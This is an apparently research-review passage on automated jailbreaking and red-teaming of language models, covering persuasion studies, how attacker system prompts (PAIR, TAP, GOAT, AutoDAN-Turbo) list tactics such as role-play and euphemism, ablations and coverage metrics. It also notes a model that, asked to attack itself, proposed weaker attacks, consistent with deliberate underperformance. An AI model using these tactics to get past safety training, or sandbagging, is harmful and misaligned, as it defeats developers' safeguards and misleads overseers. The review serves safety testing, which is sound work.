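Golchin and Wetter's scoring is harder to dismiss, because their judge had to connect each reply to the original harmful purpose. Three human experts also rated 100 of the replies, and their majority view matched the judge's on 90% of them for safety and 94% for practicality. But any two experts agreed only 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality, so a fair number of the replies must have been borderline.

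Neither study had its human raters read the rewritten requests without background, mixed in with innocent ones, and say which a good assistant should answer. Until someone does this, it's hard to say how much of euphemism's success comes from fooling the model and how much from changing what is being asked.

Ambiguity explains less about role-play, where the request can stay the same. Park and colleagues found success rates of 2% and 58% when they sent identical attack text to Llama 2 7B, so a more ambiguous request cannot explain the difference.

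### Persuasion with the question held fixed

A large experiment on persuasion offers another check, because it also kept the question the same. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances, with reasoning switched on so that the models worked through each request before replying.

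For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control with a similar length, tone and context. In the soup example, a stranger might ask for the recipe in the control, while the cook's sister asks in the persuasive version. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and type of prompt, or 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with persuasion:

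| Principle | What the prompt adds | Control | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request that the model has already granted | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A respected expert who asks | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A limited time to answer | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
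| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Penn Today reports one large increase, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when a sister asked.

The question was the same, so its ambiguity can't explain the difference. A reasonable reader might still consider who is asking, since a famous chemist is more likely than a stranger to have a legitimate purpose. That might justify some of the gain from authority. It is harder to see why being someone's sister or paying a compliment should make a request for drug synthesis more acceptable.

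The control rates make persuasion look less powerful, though. In the published example for commitment, the control is the plain question with no scene around it. If that example is typical, the models complied with the plain question 47% of the time. The example for unity casts the model as a student and has someone walk up and ask. Models complied 23% of the time when that person was a stranger and 45% when it was a sister, so the sister only brought compliance back to roughly the rate for the plain question. The persuasive versions for authority, liking and reciprocity got less compliance than the plain question. The imagined scene seems to have made these models more cautious, as some of Park and colleagues' roles did.

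Commitment gained the most, 36 points, but its control is the least closely matched. In the published example, the persuasive version begins with an exchange in which the model explains how to make a related substance. That exchange sets a precedent, as the principle intends, but it also puts relevant chemistry into the conversation, which could make the next answer easier to produce. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of the principles, because they depended heavily on each prompt's wording.

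The researchers also chose ambiguous cases, substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. That was sensible, since persuasion can't show an effect on a request that always gets the same answer. But it means the results describe borderline requests and don't show that a compliment would shift a model that refuses every time.

Compliance also seems to include partial answers, such as a list of chemicals without the quantities, since PsyPost describes the 35.3% as conversations in which the models complied "in some capacity". A language model graded the replies, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, who checked 70 conversations. That is good agreement, but the model could still have misjudged some partial answers.

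In the team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72%. The researchers attribute the smaller effect in 2026 partly to reasoning and partly to harder requests, since the earlier ones included asking the model to insult the user. In the later tests, the models sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning, such as when a user flattered them, and praise had one of the smallest effects.

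Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think the most likely cause is human text. People in that text defer to experts and help their relatives, and a model learns those patterns. Human raters then strengthen them by rewarding polite and cooperative replies. This explanation overlaps with competing objectives but predicts more specifically that the framings that work on people should also work on models. The prediction held for all seven principles, at least against their matched controls. The explanation is less useful for Park and colleagues' results, because nothing about human behaviour obviously explains why describing a model as conscientious would help one attack so much and another not at all.

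## How is a strategy list written into an attacker's system prompt?

A strategy list usually appears in the attacker's system prompt alongside a role, a goal and a description of the required output. Systems differ in how many tactics they show the attacker at once and in whether a person, a program or the attacker itself picks the next one.

### What the instructions contain

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Those for attacker models typically open with a role, such as an expert red-teaming assistant, and then state the goal. They often add that ethical constraints don't apply to the attacker. In effect this is role-play aimed at the attacker, which may have had refusal training of its own.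 (Instructions for human testers usually open with the objective, and they frequently list things the testers must not do.)

The goal is the output the attacker wants from the target, such as the soup recipe. Some instructions also define what counts as harmful, while others never mention it.

The system prompt then sets the output format, which often consists of labelled fields so that software can find the new prompt in the attacker's answer and send it to the target without the surrounding text. In Chao and colleagues' system, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker fills in one field with the new prompt and another with an assessment of whether that prompt improves on earlier ones. Writing the assessment makes the attacker reason about its failures and leaves a record that a person can read afterwards.

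The prompt often defines each tactic and gives examples. PAIR's examples include a possible reply from the target, a way to improve on it, and an explanation of why the attack might work. Examples can also steer the attacker toward a tactic that isn't listed. For instance, the attacker will probably write stories if every example in the prompt is a story.

The instructions may also cover how to use feedback, for instance by working out from the last refusal what to change. Some include an instruction to avoid tactics that have already scored badly.

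Not every team publishes the attacker's instructions. Feffer and colleagues found some full prompts in appendices, but Samvelyan and colleagues withheld theirs to prevent misuse, and other reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a tactic failed or was never given to the attacker.

### PAIR: many short conversations

PAIR runs each of its three versions of the instructions (role-play, logical appeal and authority) in its own streams, which are separate conversations between the attacker and the software. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of at most three steps each, for a limit of 90 tries per request.

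Each failure is returned only to the stream that produced it, so an attacker on its third and last step has feedback from just two failures. It receives nothing from the other 29 streams, so several streams could try the same grandmother role-play.

PAIR thus gets much of its variety from starting new streams. Chao and colleagues made the attacker's sampling fairly random so that streams with the same instructions would begin differently. They chose many short streams over a few long ones because most successes came at the first or second step and very long streams tended to get stuck in a loop.

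### TAP: keeping the best branches

*Tree of Attacks* describes an extension of PAIR called TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning. PAIR's attacker writes one prompt per step, while TAP's writes several, and a second model called the evaluator decides which are worth pursuing. In the published experiments, the attacker wrote four versions at a time. One round against the restaurant's chatbot might go like this:

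1. The attacker writes four prompts. One addresses the grandmother who invented the soup, one asks for a story about a busy night in the kitchen, one claims the head chef's approval, and one asks how to reheat leftover soup.
2. The evaluator discards the reheating question, because an answer to it would not contain the recipe.
3. The other three prompts go to the chatbot, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. The grandmother and the head chef both get refusals and score 1. The story mentions onions and a ham bone but gives no quantities, so it scores 4. Only a 10 counts as a jailbreak.
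4. TAP keeps the ten best-scoring branches. So far there are only three, so all of them survive.

In the next round, the attacker writes four new versions from each surviving branch, or 12 in all, and TAP begins to drop the weakest. Each branch has its own history, so when the attacker extends the kitchen story, the history includes the ingredients that story drew out but not the refusal in the grandmother branch.

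TAP stops at the first jailbreak or after ten rounds. With these settings, it could send at most 340 prompts for one request (4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the remaining eight). The average number sent ranged from about 12 to 116, depending on the target.

The off-topic check can also catch a euphemism so mild that it changes the request. But the check depends on the evaluator's judgement, and an evaluator could judge the question about what the kitchen stocks on soup days to be on-topic or off-topic.

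Keeping the best branches can also make the attacks less varied. A branch can have 16 descendants after two rounds, more than enough to fill all ten places. If the kitchen story scores well early, TAP may try only kitchen stories for the rest of the run.

### Four ways to supply the tactics

PAIR assigns one tactic to each stream. Its designers therefore decide how much of the budget goes to role-play, while the attacker chooses the character and what to say. If role-play fails, the instructions in that stream still recommend it.

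The second approach puts the whole list of strategies into a single prompt. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) at Meta listed seven tactics, each with a name, a definition and example conversations. Two of the seven, hypotheticals and personas, are forms of fiction. The other five dictate how the answer should begin or what it should avoid, or pair the harmful request with harmless ones. The list does not include persuasion or euphemism.

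GOAT's attacker talks to the target for up to five turns, and the target remembers the conversation, unlike in PAIR. At each turn the attacker writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress, a strategy and a message, and only the message goes to the target. The attacker may combine tactics or change them between turns, but it could also use personas every time and ignore the other tactics on the list. To add a tactic, a tester only has to describe it in plain language and doesn't need to retrain the attacker.

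A program can instead hand the attacker one strategy at a time. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, start six parallel threads by cycling through four written directives: role-play, obfuscation, authority and splitting the request into pieces. Two further directives ask for a more specific or a more complete answer. After each reply, a judge estimates whether the target engaged with the request and how specific and complete its answer was. Fixed rules then choose the next directive:

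- If the score has improved and the target is engaging, the attacker works on whichever is weaker, specificity or completeness.
- If not, it switches to a strategy that the thread has not tried, and keeps the conversation so far.
- If the thread has tried everything, it restarts from the best point that any thread has reached, with a new tactic.

The attacker model makes none of these choices. In the soup example, it would be told to use role-play and would have to invent the grandmother. The starting order matters because the main experiments allowed only ten queries per request, and querying each thread once uses six. If the program follows the order in which Tan and colleagues list the directives, role-play and obfuscation get two threads each and the other two tactics get one each.

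The fourth approach retrieves tactics from a library during the run. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each library entry records a strategy and the target's reply just before that strategy raised the score. Unlike the white-box AutoDAN, this system needs only black-box access. When a new reply arrives, the software looks for similar replies in the library and picks the strategies that produced the largest gains. If the chatbot says that the recipe stays in the family, the software might find that an emotional appeal once worked after a similar answer.

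The attacker's next instructions depend on the search results. If the library has effective strategies, the attacker must use them. If it has only ineffective ones, the attacker must avoid those and devise a new one. If the library is empty, the attacker can use any strategy.

Some systems divide the choice of strategy between models. In Xu and colleagues' RedAgent, the planning model retrieves strategies from a memory of past trials. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which deals with prompt injection, uses a model as a router to pick up to three strategies from a library. The attacker then chooses from this short list, which changes from case to case.

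| How the attacker gets its tactics | Example | Who chooses the tactic | What the attacker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per stream | PAIR | The designers, before the run | Characters, arguments and wording |
| A menu in one prompt | GOAT | The attacker, at every turn | Which tactics to use and combine, and the wording |
| One at a time | Tan and colleagues | Fixed rules, after each reply | How to carry out the current directive |
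| Retrieval from a library | AutoDAN-Turbo | A search based on the target's last reply | How to apply the retrieved strategies, or what to invent if none has worked |

Under Tan and colleagues' rules, a researcher knows which directive the attacker had when an attack succeeded. With a menu, the attacker labels its own strategy, and the label may not match what it wrote. A tactic may appear rarely in a GOAT run because it is weak against the target or because the attacker tends not to choose it.

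### What a list does to the search

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and draws from those probabilities, so the same instructions can produce many different prompts. Chao and colleagues and *Tree of Attacks* both write this as sampling from a distribution *q*. With the instructions and the history shown separately, it becomes:

*P* ~ *q*(*P* | instructions, history)

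Here *P* is the next prompt, ~ means "is drawn from", and the bar means "given". So *q* describes how likely each prompt is, given the attacker's instructions and the record of the run so far. The instructions include any directive that arrives during the run.

A strategy list changes how likely an attacker is to write each prompt, but it doesn't rule any out. Suppose an attacker with no list would ask the chatbot about the kitchen's shopping once in every 20 prompts, and an attacker told to use role-play would do so once in every 200. In 90 independent tries, the first attacker has a 99% chance of asking about the shopping at least once, and the second has a 36% chance.

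Attackers do go beyond their lists. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, recorded successful tactics that were not in their attacker's initial set. Sampling settings can restrict an attacker more than its list does. PAIR's attacker ignores the least likely words at each point, those that make up the last 10% of the probability, so it cannot write some prompts under a given set of instructions. At a temperature of zero, which Feffer and colleagues used when refining their attacks, the attacker always picks the most likely word, so the same instructions and history should produce the same prompt every time.

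The conversation history also changes the probabilities. After the target refuses the grandmother role-play several times, an attacker may become more likely to try something else, which is the purpose of the feedback. But a long history can also pull the attacker away from its goal. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, saw this in early runs of up to 30 turns. After about 15 turns, the attacker began to copy the target's friendly tone, and by the end it had stopped attacking and was thanking the target for its insights. This was probably because Owiredu-Ashley had trained the attacker on single prompts, and the conversation was filling up with polite text. Limiting runs to ten turns and instructing the attacker not to mirror the target reduced such failures.

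### When the attacker refuses

Some of the probability in *q* falls on answers that contain no attack. A request to write a jailbreak looks harmful, so a model with refusal training may decline it. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of the requests to write an attack.

Refusals like these can make a target look safer than it is. If the attacker refuses 85% of the time, only about 14 of 90 planned attempts reach the target. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of finding a jailbreak falls from 60% to 13%, even though the target hasn't changed. A safety-trained attacker will probably also refuse most often on the most dangerous requests, which are the ones a developer most needs to test.

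Rahman and colleagues had this problem with most of the models they tried as attackers. Llama 3.3 70B produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of 100 harmful goals, depending on the target, and those attacks were usually weak. Only models from the Qwen 3 family complied across the full range of goals. The results are therefore limited to what a Qwen attacker can find, and a more capable attacker might find more.

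Special training reduces refusals but may not remove them. Owiredu-Ashley trained Llama 3.1 70B on 10,724 examples to make it a willing attacker, and it still declined three times in 15 conversations. All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave up harmful content in one conversation out of five, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in two out of five. Gemini faced fewer attacks, so even this small difference is hard to interpret. (With five conversations per model, it would mean little anyway.)

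The attacker's settings can matter as well. Feffer and colleagues switched off their attacker's step-by-step reasoning because it refused when reasoning was on.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) tested whether a model could help attack itself. The model was good at explaining why an attack had failed, but when asked to write the next one, it either refused or proposed something weaker than a separate attacker did. Weak proposals are harder to notice than refusals. They are consistent with deliberate underperformance, though they don't prove it.

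Many testers avoid refusals by the attacker by choosing a model with little or no refusal training. Pavlova and colleagues used a model trained to be helpful whether or not a request was safe. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an uncensored open-weight model so that the attacker's refusals could not distort the comparison.

Software can also catch the attacker's refusals before they affect the score. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, the documentation for a testing toolkit, describes a check in which a language model reads each of the attacker's messages before the target receives it. If the attacker has refused, the run stops and the report marks it "errored" instead of "defended", unless an earlier message had already succeeded. An empty or malformed message has the same effect. Models with less safety training refuse less often, but weaker models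 produce more empty or malformed messages, so changing the attacker model can replace refusals with broken messages.

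## How much do the instructions change what the search finds?

In published tests, changing an attacker's instructions has moved its success rate by 2 to 25 percentage points. Other parts of the system, such as the choice of attacker model, can matter just as much. Most of this evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure the effect. The direct ablations all used models from 2023 and 2024. They mostly removed worked examples or weakened a demand for variety, and none removed the whole strategy list while keeping everything else the same.

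### Removing parts of PAIR's instructions

With Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR's role-play, logical appeal and authority instructions together jailbroke Vicuna on 88 of 100 requests. When Chao and colleagues looked at each version separately, role-play accounted for 82 of the 88. Authority was usually the weakest of the three.

The other two versions therefore added at most six requests. But Chao and colleagues don't say how many tries each version had on its own. If role-play had all 90, using one tactic did slightly worse than spreading the same number of tries over three. If it had only its usual share, it did nearly as well as the whole system with a fraction of the tries. Each version also has its own worked examples, and those for role-play may be better written.

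Two further tests removed material from the instructions, again with Mixtral attacking Vicuna:

| PAIR's instructions | Requests jailbroken | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93% | 13.0 |
| Without the self-assessment | 87% | 14.7 |
| Without the examples | 76% | 14.0 |

The baseline here is 93%, although the headline result for the same attacker and target is 88%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could plausibly be due to chance because the attacker samples randomly.

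If so, the five-point gap gives a rough idea of the noise. Removing the self-assessment lowered the result by six points from the higher baseline but only one point from the lower, so it may have had no effect. Removing the examples lowered it by 17 points from the higher baseline and 12 from the lower, which is harder to attribute to chance. Chao and colleagues also noticed, informally, that the attacks became more direct and less creative without examples.

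Changing the attacker model had an effect of similar size. With the complete instructions, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of the requests, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worst partly because of its safety training and partly because it followed the required output format less reliably.

### Can a better search replace the examples?

*Tree of Attacks* reports similar tests of TAP, which extends PAIR by writing several prompts at each step and keeping the best branches. Vicuna was the attacker this time, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo:

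| System | Requests jailbroken (of 50) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, complete | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP with simpler instructions | 82% | 35.0 |
| TAP without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

The simpler instructions left out the detailed examples and the self-assessment. The success rate fell from 84% to 82%, a difference of one request out of 50. But the attacker needed about 50% more queries, so the examples seem to have saved time without making many more requests breakable.

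Branching mattered far more. A version without branching, which writes one prompt per step, sends fewer queries, so the researchers ran it 40 times on each request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. It still succeeded on only 48% of requests.

This suggests that a good search can replace examples. Examples show the attacker what a promising attack looks like before it starts, but with branching it can find one by trial and error. PAIR, which had examples but no branching, did much worse than TAP without examples.

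A firmer conclusion would require testing TAP with neither examples nor branching. A score well below 48% would show that examples matter when the search is weak. The PAIR results can't replace that test because the experiments differed in almost every way. In PAIR, Mixtral attacked Vicuna, a much easier target than GPT-4 Turbo, and a different judge scored the replies to a different set of requests. Examples might also help Mixtral more than Vicuna when each is the attacker. The query counts aren't comparable either, because Chao and colleagues averaged only over successes, while the TAP figures include failures.

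The simpler TAP instructions also kept the advice to disguise sensitive words, use role-play and choose euphemisms. The test therefore shows the effect of removing the attacker's examples, but not of removing its list of strategies.

The model that scores the replies can matter more than the attacker's instructions. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as TAP's evaluator, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because the weaker evaluator often labeled failed attempts as jailbreaks, which ended the search early. GPT-4 also wrongly accepted about 13% of the failures. When the researchers graded the replies themselves, without seeing which method had produced them, TAP's lead over PAIR shrank from 40 points to 18.

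### Dividing a budget between tactics

A strategy list also affects how an attacker divides its attempts. Suppose the restaurant's tester can afford 30 attempts to get the soup recipe. If the attempts are independent, the formula for repeated tries extends to several tactics:

P(at least one success) = 1 − ∏ₖ (1 − *p*ₖ)^(*n*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the chance that one attempt with tactic *k* works, and *n*ₖ is the number of attempts with that tactic. Multiplying the terms for all the tactics together (∏) gives the chance that every attempt fails.

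Say that role-play works on 10% of attempts against one chatbot, an appeal to authority on 2% and euphemism on 1%. A second chatbot never falls for role-play, but authority works 2% of the time and euphemism 10%. These are invented rates, chosen to show how the arithmetic works:

| Chatbot | Role-play | Authority | Euphemism | All 30 attempts on role-play | 10 attempts on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
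| First | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.958 | 0.742 |
| Second | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.715 |

Spreading the attempts evenly across tactics lowers the chance of success by about 22 percentage points against the first chatbot and raises it by about 72 against the second. An even split is useful because the tester doesn't know each tactic's success rate. A tester who did would use only the best tactic.

Role-play alone is the better choice only if the tester is more than about 77% sure of facing the first chatbot. Above that threshold, 0.958*w* is greater than 0.742*w* + 0.715(1 − *w*), where *w* is the chance of facing the first chatbot. A developer who has just trained a model to resist role-play should probably expect something closer to the second chatbot.

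### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula gives too high a success rate when some requests are much harder than others. For example, a tactic that always worked on one request in ten and never on the rest would average a 10% success rate per attempt, the same as role-play against the first chatbot. But 30 attempts at each request would still succeed on only 10% of the requests, not 96%.

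Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models, 49 times each, under various sampling settings. More random settings mostly left the average success rate per reply at about 20% but raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once. The chance of success fell for many requests, but for others it rose from almost zero to a small chance, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

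Attempts also resemble one another. *Tree of Attacks* reports that many of the opening prompts in PAIR's parallel streams used nearly identical strategies, probably because the streams all start with the same empty history. If a chatbot refuses a prompt that asks it to play a grandmother, it will probably refuse the same prompt with only the grandmother's name changed, so ten such attempts are less useful than ten different ideas.

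Feedback also makes later attempts depend on earlier ones. In the TAP experiments, the attacker was significantly more likely to write an off-topic prompt if its previous prompt had been off-topic.

Judging errors accumulate over repeated attempts, as successes do. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as jailbreaks, independently each time, 30 refusals have a 26% chance of producing at least one false jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that judges can also make more errors with some attack methods than with others. New instructions could therefore raise the measured success rate without increasing the number of harmful answers.

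### Telling the attacker to try something different

One way to avoid near-copies is to ask for variety. In *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024) built an attacker called DAGR that alternates between two sets of instructions. Under the first set, which encourages creativity and fiction, the attacker writes a prompt as different as possible from the earlier ones. If that prompt fails, the attacker follows the second set and writes close variations on it in milder or more indirect language. In the soup example, the attacker might write a prompt set in a cookery museum, reword it a few times with euphemisms, and then replace the museum with something new.

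Zhao and colleagues changed one part of the first set of instructions at a time:

| Instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 100% |
| Without examples of the target's replies | 90% |
| Without examples of attacks | 85% |
| With slightly weaker encouragement to vary | 80% |
| With much weaker encouragement to vary | 80% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 75% |

On these figures, asking for variety matters about as much as giving examples. But every result is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test of only 20 requests. If so, the difference between 100% and 80% is four requests, and the order of the middle rows means very little. Zhao and colleagues had also repeatedly refined the instructions on a small set of requests. If they used the same set here, the complete version had an advantage, because almost any change to instructions tuned on those requests would lower the results.

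It's also odd that slightly weaker and much weaker encouragement gave the same result. In a separate test, the researchers wrote three versions of the instructions, asking for high, average and low variety, and checked that the resulting prompts varied as requested. Success rose with variety in that test, which makes the effect more believable.

Another experiment held the total at 24 prompts and changed the balance between new ideas and rewordings:

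| New ideas | Rewordings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 55% |
| 5 | 19 | 75% |
| 8 | 16 | 60% |
| 24 | 0 | 55% |

Mixing rewordings with new ideas did better than either alone. An attacker wastes attempts if it keeps rewording one bad idea or abandons every idea after a single try. The test is too small to show that five is the best number.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how many earlier prompts the attacker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, could see. The success rate was 75% with three or five prompts and 50% with eight. They explain that eight prompts were too long for the model, so part of its instructions got cut off. A tester who doesn't check for this could mistake the lower success rate for a safer target.

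DAGR's lead over other systems is less informative than these tests. On Vicuna, DAGR succeeded on 96% of requests, compared with 22% for TAP and 28.5% for PAIR. In its own paper, TAP succeeded on 98% of requests on Vicuna, though the requests were different. Zhao and colleagues gave all three systems GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and evaluator and limited them to 15 minutes per request. TAP had done very badly with that evaluator in its designers' own tests, so the set-up probably explains much of the gap.

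### Attackers with short instructions

An attacker can also get some results without any examples. In *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary chat models as attackers, with short instructions and no special training. They used four models (two sizes of Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 100 harmful questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the replies from 1, a refusal, to 5, the most harmful.

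The table gives the average across the four models when each attacked a copy of itself. Except in the first row, each result is the highest score from five turns or attempts:

| Method | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Ask the question once | 1.07 |
| Ask, then keep requesting a different answer | 1.23 |
| Start with the plain question, then let the attacker continue | 1.52 |
| Let the attacker choose its own opening | 1.74 |
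| Make separate attempts, with past failures visible | 1.84 |
| Choose an opening, and keep the best of five messages at each turn | 2.07 |

The second row is the fairest baseline because it also allows five replies but uses no attacker model. An attacker with short instructions did only slightly better than this baseline. Even the best method averaged only about 2, which on this scale means a warning or some general information.

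Letting the attacker choose its opening raised the average score from 1.52 to 1.74. The visitor to the restaurant, for example, could begin by chatting about winter food and bring up the soup later. Scores rose against three of the models and fell slightly against the smaller Llama 2. As in TAP, the highest score came from writing several messages and keeping the best, but this took five times as many calls to the attacker and the target.

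However, these attackers' short instructions did include a list of strategies: impersonation, extreme politeness and creative purposes. Kour and colleagues observed that the attackers mostly used these three and often tried several in the same conversation, but they didn't count how often and had no comparison group with a different list. The observation still fits the idea that attackers stay close to what their instructions suggest. Kour and colleagues say that a broader range of ideas might have made the attackers more effective.

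### A gap in the newer evidence

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that removes the strategy list from an attacker's instructions and tests the effect on a current model. One may exist, perhaps in the appendix of a paper on another topic.

The closest comparison is in *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), which describes two versions of an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. The version with prior knowledge of jailbreaks had an average success rate of 65%, compared with 56% for the version without it. The version without it also tended to settle on a few approaches that worked, which made its attacks less varied. This suggests a good starting set of tactics can help an attacker explore. But the attacker gained its knowledge through training, so the result may not hold for tactics listed in a prompt.

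It's hard to guess what a test on newer models would show. A recent attacker model's training data probably covers role-play and euphemism, so it might not need a list. But newer models also tend to follow instructions more closely, so a short list might restrict them more than it restricted Vicuna. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) gives its attacker no human-written strategies and asks for new topics, but that alone doesn't show what the same attacker would do with a list.

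### Success rate and coverage

The results so far measure whether the attacker succeeds, but not how many different weaknesses it finds, which is called coverage. PAIR and TAP both stop working on a request after the first jailbreak, so their success rates are a poor measure of coverage. PAIR's logic and authority instructions added at most six successes to those from role-play, but they could still have exposed two more weaknesses for a developer to fix.

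An attacker can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to attack a smaller one, Phi-4-mini. In the instructions, Tava gave the attacker the request and told it the test was authorised, but included no strategies or examples. Tava rewarded the attacker only for success. Tava also trained the target on the attacks that had worked, but the success rates below come from tests against its original version.

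Tava ran the experiment three times. Before training, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 0% to 4% of 26 test requests. After training, it succeeded on 58% to 81%, and with eight attempts the attacker succeeded on all of them. But the differences between its attacks on the same request shrank by 37% to 39%, as measured by a program that compares the meaning of texts. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed this loss of variety. The trained attacker also wrote longer prompts, which tend to score as more alike. After adjusting for length, the loss was about 28% to 32%.

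The mix of successful tactics changed too:

| Tactic | Untrained attacker | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction and hypotheticals | 0% | 63.2% |
| Asking for another format, such as a summary or code | 65% | 15.7% |
| Harmless-looking background | 0% | 11.1% |
| Telling the target to ignore its rules | 30% | 7.7% |
| Role-play | 0% | 2.2% |
| Obfuscation, including euphemism | 5% | 0.1% |
| Claims of authority | 0% | 0.0% |

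The first column is only a rough guide because it covers 20 successes, while the second covers 5,616. Role-play's share is tiny here, but it accounted for 82 of 88 successes in PAIR. The models were different, and the labels also exaggerate the contrast. A program gave each attack only the label whose description it most resembled, so an attack that used a character in a story could easily count as fiction rather than role-play. The two categories overlap in PAIR too, where the role-play instructions include an example that asks for part of a novel.

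Chance also affected the mix. In two runs with identical instructions, fiction and hypotheticals made up 79% of the successes by the end of one and only 32% by the end of the other. Tava didn't test an attacker with a strategy list, so we can't tell whether a list would have preserved more variety. The decision to stop was partly due to budget and came after measurements had shown diversity falling, which could make the loss look somewhat larger or more certain than it is.

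Other automated attackers have similarly narrowed their range of strategies. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, cites GPT-Red, an OpenAI attacker that ended up using only a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. In another system, two of seven strategies supplied about 80% of the examples the attacker learned from.

An attacker can vary its strategies and still succeed. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes a reward that favours strategies the attacker has seldom used and discourages it from repeating the same personas, settings and formats. The resulting attacker succeeded on 98.8% of AdvBench requests within ten attempts, and its diversity score was 2.1 times that of the rival with the highest success rate.

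Defences can also rank differently on success rate and coverage. In *AutoPI*'s tests, PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate more than two other defences did, but it removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON, one of the other two, removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least some of the time. *AutoPI* therefore recommends reporting coverage alongside the success rate.

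To report coverage, testers need to decide what to count. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, counts pairs of a risk type and an attack strategy. Its nine risk types and twelve strategies make 108 possible pairs. Within its first 500 successful attacks, the system had used every strategy and found every type of risk. It had covered more than 95 pairs when the attack came from the agent's own internal state, but just over 65 when it came from the outside environment.

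A count like this shows which combinations still need testing, which an overall success rate would hide. But the count depends on the same kind of list that the attacker uses, so a tester could report full coverage without trying any tactic missing from the list.

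## Can a red-teaming system find tactics that nobody listed?

Automated systems can find many successful attacks without a human-written list of tactics. AutoDAN-Turbo builds its own list from attempts that worked, AutoRedTeamer adds attacks from research papers, and Jailbreak-Zero gives its attacker no tactics. But most of the tactics in their published examples are familiar ones, such as fiction, persuasion and rewording, under new names.

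### AutoDAN-Turbo: a library of past successes

AutoDAN-Turbo starts with an empty library. The attacker tries each of 50 harmful requests up to 150 times, using any approach it can think of. Software then picks pairs of attempts at random. If one scored higher than the other, a model called the summariser names and defines whatever seems to have made the difference, and this becomes a library entry. For example, if a plain request for the soup recipe scores 1 and a request that mentions a sick relative scores 4, the summariser might record an emotional appeal. (The two prompts may differ in other ways too, so the summariser is partly guessing.)

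Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo on the 400 requests in HarmBench, after five more rounds of learning on those same requests. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, it succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests across eight targets. Rainbow Teaming, which uses a fixed list of tactics, averaged 33.1%, and PAIR averaged 22.8%. Practising on the test requests probably gave AutoDAN-Turbo only a small advantage, because its success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets. Against Claude 2, it succeeded on only 3% of requests, compared with 2% for simply asking.

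These results don't show how much the library contributed, because the rival systems differ in many other ways and the main experiments don't include the same attacker without its library. The closest evidence is that AutoDAN-Turbo improved more with additional queries than PAIR did. Against Llama 3 70B, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 11.3% of requests after 10 queries per request and 63.8% after 125, while PAIR started at 9.5% and stopped improving at 21.5%. With one fixed library of 21 strategies, success against Llama 3 70B also varied with the attacker model, from 41.3% to 58.8%.

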